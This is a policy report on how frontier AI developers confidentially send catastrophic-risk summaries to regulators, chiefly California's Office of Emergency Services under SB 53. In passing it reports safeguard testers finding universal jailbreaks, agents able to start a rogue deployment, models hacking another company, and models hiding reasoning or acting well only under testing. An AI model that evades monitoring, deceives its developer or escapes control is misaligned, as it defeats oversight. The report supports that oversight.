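# Confidential submission of AI catastrophic risk assessments to government authorities

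## Why governments ask for AI risk assessments in private

Several governments now want the companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, and to send some of their findings confidentially to a public authority. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency-services office. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect from January 2027. In the European Union, developers that have signed a code of practice send a longer document, the Model Report, to the European Commission's AI Office.

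### What a risk assessment contains

A developer first measures what a model can do in a dangerous field. It then tests the model's safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers or software that monitors for misuse. Based on those results, someone in the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the model can go into use.

In a simple test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, volunteers write a laboratory procedure for work with a virus, some with the model's help and some without, and specialists mark the results. The difference between the groups' results, which researchers call uplift, is an estimate of how much the model adds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a virology trial of this general kind on its model Mythos Preview. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal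 AI Model Use* that the trial compared people using Mythos Preview with people using an older Claude model and people with no AI help. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer.

When a model provides high uplift, the developer still has to find out how hard it is to get the same help from the protected version. If it is easy, the developer can add filters, restrict access or hold the model back. The state laws require large developers to publish a framework that describes their danger thresholds and how they respond when a model reaches one. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the laws set no minimum standard for the framework, so the company makes the final judgement.

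### Why the results can be too sensitive to publish

Publishing a one-line result ("the model gives significant help to novices") does little harm, but a full account of the virology test could include the steps on which the model helped most and the wording that got past its filters. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They think developers can safely publish general information about risks, especially when other models have already shown the same risk, but should first give details of a specific weakness to the people able to fix it.

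Tests of safeguards produce many such details. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found several ways to get past the safeguards, including "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a benefit of openness towards outsiders. It is also a good reason to limit which outsiders get access, because an attacker could have used any of the findings until the companies fixed the weaknesses.

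Publishing details of a company's internal security can also be risky. An assessment may record how many employees can access an unprotected model, how the company vets them and what its monitoring fails to catch. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting this material in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide if it were public. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could also exploit it.

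Confidential submission also protects trade secrets. The share of computing power that a company devotes to its own research could reveal its strategy, and details of a model's family could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. News of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work might also push competitors to speed up, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate risk of disclosure. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors. For some facts, a short delay before publication would be enough.

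Companies also have a less respectable reason for preferring privacy. News that models work for long stretches with little human supervision could embarrass a developer or attract regulators, and Charnock and colleagues concede that careful summaries cannot remove that worry. An outsider who sees a redaction cannot tell whether it protects the public or the company. In California, the legislature had to justify the secrecy explicitly because the state constitution gives the public a right of access to official records. According to the text in the policy archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that some information in the reports could endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident if it became public. The finding does not mention trade secrets, although other parts of the law protect them.

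### Why a government wants them anyway: "trust but verify"

The reasoning behind the state laws comes largely from the California Report. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill whose requirements included annual outside audits. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. Their working group published the California Report in June 2025. The next month Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, and *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new version as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

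Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, so a government that ignored their expertise would regulate badly. But if it simply took their word, it could repeat what happened with the energy industry, where companies understood the effects of fossil fuels on the climate and did not fully share what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues therefore propose that the state rely on developers' accounts but make sure that others can check them, partly by protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers.

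They also give reasons why a government in particular needs the information. It buys AI systems and should know what it is buying. It has to decide whether existing safety practices are good enough or new rules are needed, and when it enforces existing rules, knowing how each company behaves helps it decide where to focus a small staff. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that, because AI changes so quickly, early rules may entrench the wrong policy, while late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence before lawmakers commit themselves to further rules.

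Bommasani and colleagues think that policy should often favour publication, because journalists, academics and citizens are frequently the first to notice a technology's harms and governments have limited resources. They accept that disclosure to a government agency alone "may be appropriate" in some cases. Companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk, they say, if the government can show good information security. They also take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which disclosure becomes a substitute for improvement. Their remedies are public scrutiny and a concrete plan for using what companies disclose. A private submission gives up most of the public scrutiny, so the plan matters more. A company's summary of its own assessment also meets only the "trust" half of the principle, because the government cannot verify the findings from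 the summary alone.

### Internal use

Under all three state laws, the periodic private submissions cover only the risk from internal use, which means a developer's use of its own models inside the company. The statutes don't define the term. Delaney and colleagues apply it to unreleased models and to released models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Charnock and colleagues instead apply it to any model that a developer uses for sensitive tasks such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if the public can use the same model.

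Reports published at release miss much of this. The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use a new model throughout its research department, and lend it to outside testers, before any public report is due.

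Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it on April 7, and then offered it only to selected cybersecurity partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Delaney and colleagues think that internal periods have generally become shorter since GPT-4, though their exact length is often unknown. They also think competition could lengthen these periods, because a developer may prefer to keep a model that speeds up AI research from its competitors. Some models may never be released.

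Before release, a model may be able to do more damage than it could once customers are using it, because it may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). Delaney and colleagues identify two sources of danger. An employee could misuse or steal the model, or the model could act harmfully on its own, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor.

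There is some evidence that the second danger is more than theoretical. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR drew partly on non-public information that the four companies chose to share, whereas a legal duty to report does not depend on companies' goodwill.

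### The definitions the state laws share

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow the text of California's law nearly word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the three states' thresholds as materially identical.

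A **catastrophic risk** arises when a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, may materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The risk must be both foreseeable and material. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
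- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). They also exclude lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The California State Assembly's committee analysis lists several of these exclusions among the amendments that narrowed SB 53 before it passed.

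The definition excludes available information, so in the virology example, the model's answers fall outside it if they only repeat what a library holds. This is one more reason to compare the model's users with people working without AI. The definition also requires a "single incident", so a thousand small frauds by a thousand copies of a model might add up to $1 billion without meeting it.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must submit the private periodic summaries, so a well-funded laboratory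 with a powerful model but no revenue would be exempt, even if it used the model heavily internally.

### Four channels of information

The private summary is one of four ways information about these risks can leave a company. California and Illinois provide for all four, while New York's act has no whistleblower section.

| Channel | What sets it off | Who sends it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
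| Public report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Anyone, with redactions |
| Private periodic submission | The calendar, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | A limited group of officials |
| Incident report | A critical safety incident | Every frontier developer; members of the public may also report | The authority and any public body to which it passes the report |
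| Whistleblower report | An employee's reasonable belief that there is a serious danger or a breach of the law | The employee, by choice | The official or manager who receives it |

Redaction limits what the public can learn from published assessments. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

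The incident channel covers only four kinds of **critical safety incident**: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company therefore does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as an incident if nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows. A private periodic summary can cover such dangers earlier, while they are still estimates, if the company has assessed them.

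Whistleblowers can correct what a company writes about itself. In California and Illinois, special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside that group may never see the company's summary, but one who does and notices a false statement can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, though not on the special protections.

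### Three questions for every case

Outsiders cannot read a private submission, so they have to judge each system described below by its rules on what the company sends, who may see it, and what the authority can do with it. A table of test results with the methods behind it allows an official to disagree with the company's conclusion, whereas a paragraph reporting that risk is low does not. Access may extend beyond the authority's own staff to other agencies that receive a copy and to members of the public who file a freedom-of-information request. Some authorities can demand more information or order changes to a model, while others may have little power beyond receiving the document and keeping it safe.

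## California: private summaries to the Office of Emergency Services

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws to take effect, and the summaries it requires go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office coordinates the state's response to disasters. It also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the State Threat Assessment System, so some of its staff already work on security. It does not license or inspect AI companies, and SB 53 gave it no power to do so.

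### What a developer has to send

Section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code, added by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company. It must do so every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

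The act does not specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could leave out its test results, its methods and even the names of the models without breaking an express rule. Incident reports, by contrast, must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

Because the act calls for a summary of "any" assessment, a company has to cover every assessment it carried out in a quarter, but a company that carried out none apparently has nothing to send. The act does not require it to report that it made no assessments. If a quarter passes without a summary, Cal OES therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the developer assessed nothing or broke the law.

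How much a developer assesses depends on its own frontier AI framework. Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics. The tenth is how the developer "approaches" assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The act sets no minimum for the assessments or the reviews. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks.

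Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test each new model for sabotage, weapons knowledge and hacking ability before staff receive it, and to repeat the tests every quarter. Another promises a yearly review by a senior manager. Both can comply with the law. The first will have material for a long summary four times a year, while the second could send one paragraph a year, if a yearly schedule counts as reasonable. A developer can also be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

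Publishing the framework partly offsets this. Anyone can read what a company has promised to assess, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much a summary could contain, even though they will never see it.

Cal OES has no express power to approve or reject a developer's schedule. If a company chose to report once a year and Cal OES thought that was too infrequent, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable. The sentence on schedules ends with "with written updates, as appropriate", which could refer to changes in the schedule or to new information about risk. If it refers only to the schedule, a developer that finds a serious new danger the day after sending a summary can wait three months to report it, unless the danger amounts to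 a critical safety incident.

Even the default interval between summaries is long by the industry's standards. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for only six weeks before announcing it. A model could go from first internal use to public release between two summaries, and Cal OES would then learn about the risks of its internal use only after customers had it.

### The portal

Developers submit their summaries online to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The centre's web page on the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to one portal for both periodic summaries and incident reports. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The page quotes the law's sentence on summaries in full and refers readers to the bill for further detail. It has no template, list of topics or sample summary.

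Cal OES could probably add a common form, because the act requires it to "establish a mechanism" for submitting summaries, which could include a form with questions. It is doubtful that a company would have to answer them, because the act lets Cal OES make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Without a common form, summaries from different companies, or even from the same company in different quarters, may have too little in common for an official to compare.

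The California Department of Technology directs developers to the same centre for their reports. Under the act, it must also advise the Legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its advice could change how many companies have to send summaries, but only if the Legislature amends the law.

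### From publication to private submission

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish these assessments on their websites, according to the same committee's analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener had announced that version, which added public transparency requirements, a week before the hearing. Amendments of September 5 replaced publication with a private summary, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

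| | Bill in July 2025 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of any such assessment |
| Readers | Anyone | Personnel with a specific need to know |
| Timing | A schedule in days, which the developer publishes in its safety protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES |
| Sensitive details | The developer may redact them, but must describe and justify the redactions | The developer decides what to include in the summary |
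| Published account of methods | The testing procedures, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" the risk |

The September amendments, which removed public access to internal-use assessments, also removed a requirement for independent audits that the committee had added in July. Starting in 2030, auditors would have checked each year whether a developer was following its own safety protocol, including the part on internal use. The July bill would also have made developers disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, but the final act has no such rule.

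The committee's September analysis lists the move to private summaries among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) also attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Three lobby groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected. They wrote jointly that quarterly reports were unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from Cal OES, so without "ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe.

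Their concern about theft is reasonable, since a file of summaries from every large developer would be a more attractive target than any one company's. Their second argument, that the California Report warned against "this level of disclosure", is weaker. The passage they quoted is advice about publishing details of specific weaknesses, so it doesn't count against giving a state office a confidential summary.

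Anthropic supported the bill and listed the confidential summaries among its useful features. It argued that the law would require all large developers to follow existing good practice, when they might otherwise cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. This argument supports compulsory disclosure whether the assessments are confidential or published.

The best argument for privacy is that it lets developers be candid. An honest assessment of internal use describes a company's own controls and where they fail, and a company that had to publish it might redact everything of interest. Cal OES could learn much more from a private summary than anyone would from a redacted public document. But the act does not require developers to give more detail in return for secrecy. It requires less than the July bill did, because a summary has replaced the assessment itself.

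Supporters of publication can point out that the July bill already let developers redact sensitive material, so the need to protect secrets does not fully explain the change. They can also cite the act's findings, in which the Legislature declared that, as companies research the effects of their technology, public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" about what frontier AI can do.

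The September analysis also repeats the California Report's comparison to tobacco companies, which concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The report concluded that policymakers and outside experts should see companies' internal risk research. The private summaries give a state office some of that research, but outside experts don't receive them.

Lawmakers could have adopted a compromise from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have given redacted records to the public and the Attorney General, and let the Attorney General request the full versions. This would have led to disputes over what a company may redact, but the public could have read part of the records and the Attorney General could have checked what was removed. SB 53 as signed gives neither of them this access to assessments of risk from internal use.

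### Who may read a summary

Section 22757.13(b) requires Cal OES to "take all necessary precautions" to restrict reports about internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know the information", and to protect them from unauthorised access. The act does not define this need or specify who decides which personnel have it, so Cal OES presumably decides. There are no specific rules on encryption, how long to keep the summaries or telling a developer about a leak, so the "ironclad safeguards" that the industry groups wanted depend on the office's own practice.

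Section 22757.13(f) exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask a state agency for its documents. The exemption covers each summary in full, so Cal OES does not have to show that a particular passage is a trade secret or would help an attacker. The exemption also does not expire, so a summary remains exempt even if the developer retired the model years ago.

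The exemption may not cover other records related to a summary, though. It applies to "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use". A developer's letter telling Cal OES that it will report once a year is arguably not such a report, and neither is a log of when summaries arrived. A journalist could request both and might learn which companies report and how often. Cal OES could still look for another exemption in the Public Records Act.

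The exemption also applies only to requests under the public records act, so it does not change litigants' rights to evidence. If people injured in an AI-assisted attack sued a developer and asked for its summaries, the company could not use the exemption to withhold its own copies, and SB 53 creates no privilege for them. The company could still claim that they contain trade secrets or ask the judge to restrict who sees them.

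If the plaintiffs instead subpoenaed Cal OES, the office could invoke section 1040 of California's Evidence Code, which protects official information that a public employee acquired in confidence. A judge would normally weigh the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. The protection becomes absolute if a statute forbids disclosure, and Cal OES might argue that the need-to-know rule does so. That argument is uncertain because the rule requires the office to take precautions but does not expressly forbid it to comply with a court order. In a case under federal law, federal privilege rules would normally apply instead.

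It is unclear whether legislators may see the summaries. The public-records exemption does not settle the question, because their powers do not depend on the Public Records Act. SB 53 lists the Legislature among the bodies that may receive incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention summaries in that provision, so Cal OES could refuse a senator's informal request with some justification. The Legislature can also issue subpoenas, and a dispute over one would test whether the need-to-know rule applies to elected officials.

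### What Cal OES may do with a summary

Most of the act's rules on what happens after a document arrives apply only to incidents.

| Rule in section 22757.13 | Incident report from a developer | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES must review it | Yes | No provision |
| Cal OES may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies | Yes | No provision |
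| Cal OES must cover it, in anonymised form, in an annual report from 2027 | Yes, once reviewed | No provision |
| Only personnel with a need to know may have access | Yes, if it relates to internal use | Yes |
| Exempt from the Public Records Act | Yes | Yes |

Cal OES may read the summaries, and the need-to-know rule implies that someone will, but the agency has no express duty to read them. Lawmakers may not learn how many summaries it receives, because the annual report has to cover only critical safety incidents. Cal OES could volunteer the number.

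SB 53 is less clear on whether Cal OES may share a summary with another public body. It lists the reports that Cal OES may pass on, and summaries are not among them. Lawyers often infer that a legislature meant to exclude whatever a list omits. The drafters are unlikely to have forgotten summaries, since they dealt with them elsewhere in the same section. On this reading, Cal OES cannot share a summary with another public body.

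There are also good arguments that Cal OES may share the summaries. The act does not forbid sharing, and the need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without saying they must work for Cal OES. The rule also covers all reports related to internal use, including reports of incidents with internal models, which the act expressly allows Cal OES to send to other bodies, so restricted access is compatible with sharing. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the government timely information. It would be odd if Cal OES could not show the state's public-health officials a summary revealing that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen.

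The omission seems to weigh heavily against routine sharing, such as forwarding every summary to the Governor or a federal agency. Cal OES has a stronger case for showing one summary to an official who needs it for a specific purpose. Until a court rules or the Legislature amends the act, a cautious official may choose not to share summaries at all.

The uncertainty matters most for the Attorney General, the only person who can sue under these provisions. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General an explicit right to request unredacted records, and SB 53 has no equivalent for summaries. Several routes remain open:

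- Cal OES could treat a state lawyer who is investigating a developer as someone with a need to know.
- The Attorney General could demand the summary from the company, by investigative subpoena or through discovery once a lawsuit has begun.
- An employee whom the whistleblower rules protect could hand over a copy if it appeared to reveal a serious danger or a breach of the act. The Attorney General may then pass that employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government.

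The Attorney General can therefore probably obtain a summary, but first needs a reason to ask for it. Cal OES has no duty to alert the Attorney General to a summary that looks thin, late or false. The July version of the bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but the final act sends them to Cal OES. Companies may be franker with an office that cannot sue them, but the Attorney General, who enforces the law, may never read the summaries.

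Federal rules could replace part of the California system. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, Cal OES may recognise them, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with section 22757.13. The duty to send summaries would continue because it is in a separate section, 22757.12. A federal law that overrode all state AI laws would end that duty, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

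### Penalties and false statements

A large developer that fails to send a "compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. A developer that skipped an assessment promised in its framework and then sent no summary might face two penalties, although the act does not explain how to count violations.

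Because the act does not define the contents of a summary, a missing or very late one is much easier to punish than a vague one. The act partly addresses this by banning developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it covers private summaries. The word "misleading" should also cover some omissions. If a company ran two sabotage tests and described only the one that the model passed, its summary could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

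The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company reports no sign of sabotage because its monitoring software raised no alarms, but the software covered only half of the model's activity. If the person who wrote the summary knew this, the statement was not made in good faith. If nobody had checked, the statement may have been honest, but the Attorney General could argue that it was unreasonable. A bare conclusion such as "we consider the risk low" would be much harder to challenge, because it contains few facts to disprove. The ban could therefore encourage short summaries, since every added detail might turn out to be wrong.

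The September amendments added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The industry groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, which the final act does not give. The sum is small for the companies the rule covers, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, because the rule applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties, while SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction.

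### Staffing and the first year of reporting

The state planned a small operation. According to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the Governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES, which has about 1,900 positions, to carry out SB 53. By comparison, the Governor requested three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations. The SB 53 money was to set up channels for incident reports and summaries, and the proposal did not mention analysing them.

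Because of late amendments, the fiscal analysis during the bill's passage omitted Cal OES's costs, which suggests that nobody had publicly worked out what resources reading the summaries would take. The other request was for eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for the Department of Justice's work under the act. In March 2026, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both requests open for a later decision.

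In June 2026 Michael Chen, who had worked at the evaluation organisation METR, began a residency at Cal OES as AI Science Advisor. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) describes his job as advising senior officials on subjects that include risks from developers' internal use of AI, such as sabotage by AI agents and the automation of AI research. At METR he had helped to review a developer's own report on sabotage risk. That experience makes him an obvious candidate to read the summaries and judge how thorough they are, but the act would not let him demand the underlying assessments.

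A developer that has followed the default schedule since January 2026 would have sent three summaries by early December, with a fourth due around the end of the year. Cal OES's page for the law does not show how many summaries have arrived, which companies sent them or whether any developer has chosen a longer schedule. If a developer missed a deadline, the public would probably find out only through a lawsuit, a leak or a successful request for related records.

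The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, in November 2026. Singer and colleagues argue in the guide that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risk for years. One of those choices is how detailed the frameworks should be. This strongly affects the summaries, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it carries out, and its framework largely determines which those are. If the state obtained more specific frameworks, it would probably get fuller summaries without changing the rule on summaries.

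The guide's title calls for verification, but the act gives Cal OES little power to verify assessments of internal use, since the office cannot question the people who made an assessment or test the model itself. It would help if California followed the guide's broader recommendations to build its capacity for evaluating AI systems and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. That work would happen inside the companies, possibly long before a release, so the internal-use summaries are one of the few legal channels through which the state might receive early evidence of it.

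Chen co-wrote the guide before he joined Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer, also helped lead the California Report and has since joined Anthropic.

Pressure for a stricter law has grown since the summer. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after its models broke into another company's systems, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Governor of California set out proposals for mandatory state standards, independent testing and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

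## What a summary can contain: evidence from published company risk reports

Outsiders cannot read the summaries sent to Cal OES, so published documents are the best guide to what they could contain. Anthropic has released several long reports on the risks of its models, including one that only its own staff use, and METR has reviewed parts of these reports. Policy researchers have also proposed a standard for reporting on internal use.

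### A proposed standard

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide mainly for the safety teams that will have to write the reports. They want each report to be a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's use of a model is acceptably safe. The company has to show that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems the public can already use, not that it carries no risk.

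The argument covers both harmful action by the model and misuse or theft by an employee. For each, the company presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

| | Harmful action by the model | Misuse or theft by an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at hacking, persuasion and AI research; ability to hide its reasoning | Help the model gives with weapons, compared with public models |
| Motive | Behaviour in staged situations where the model seems unobserved; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour in real use | Background checks; security violations; number of staff flagged as a concern |
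| Opportunity | Systems the model can reach; share of known bad behaviour that monitoring catches; rate of false alarms | Number of people at each level of access, including access to versions with weaker filters |

Delaney and colleagues ask for all three because each can fail. An argument that a model lacks the means to do harm stops holding as models improve. Controls that limit opportunity can have undiscovered weaknesses, so a company should regularly test its controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because a model may behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested.

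Some of the proposed figures would also show a government how fast AI development is moving. A company could report how much computing power it uses for experiments designed by AI models compared with those designed by people, or how much AI-written code enters its products without human review.

Under the proposal, a developer would send a new safety case when it starts using a system riskier than anything it has released, and an update within 14 days if events undermine the existing case. Quarterly reports would be a backstop, covering the many small changes that together make a system more dangerous. If little changed during a quarter, the report could largely repeat the previous one.

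Two of the guide's drafting rules would be especially useful to Cal OES, which cannot demand answers to follow-up questions. A company should present the best counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain why it left out any of the standard evidence. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. METR explained such an omission in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, stating that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

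The comparison with public models is a weaker part of the proposal. If every company releases more dangerous models, the baseline rises, and each new internal model can still appear to add little risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slip across the industry. An official would therefore want the company's estimates of both total and added risk.

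### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic's reports give both kinds of estimate and are detailed enough for readers to challenge. In the first, a pilot, Anthropic (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The company stopped collecting evidence for the pilot on August 20, 2025 and finished the text on October 26.

In February 2026, Anthropic followed with a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. One of its claims was that the model could not undermine tests of its own alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument relies on the model's limited capabilities, so Anthropic would need a different one for a more reliable model.

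Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the 186-page document and highlights a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. From that comparison alone, a state official would learn that a company's internal model was well ahead of its public ones.

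Anthropic's argument about misaligned models starts from a formula. It divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

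The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic supported each quantity with written arguments rather than precise measurements, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, and its alignment tests. It also argued that current models are poor at hiding what they do. In its view, a model would probably have to reason at length to carry out a serious plot, and monitoring would catch it at least once.

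Together, these claims imply a very low risk. Anthropic still raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

Mowshowitz accepts the low rating for present models, and he praises Anthropic for revealing problems that it could have kept quiet. But he disputes several steps in the argument:

- The factors are not independent. If a model had widespread misalignment and Anthropic had failed to notice it, the company had probably not guarded against it either.
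- Much of the evidence that models cannot hide their actions comes from tests. A model that was good at hiding might recognise the tests and behave accordingly.
- Anthropic may overrate its ability to notice trouble. It discovered only in a later review that models in an evaluation had had unintended internet access 141,006 times.
- The company examined eight ways in which a model could deliberately cause a catastrophe, and excluded harm from carelessness. Ruling out eight routes does not rule out a ninth.

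The first objection seems the most serious, because multiplying several small numbers justifies a very small one only if no single mistake could make them all wrong. Anthropic partly concedes this, acknowledging that if models are better at hiding than it believes, many of its other claims fail too. An official given only the word "low" could not find this weak point.

### Outside reviews and redactions

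METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, with varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts. It also gave METR the unredacted Opus 4.6 report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of that report, dated February 11 and March 3, because Anthropic was revising it.

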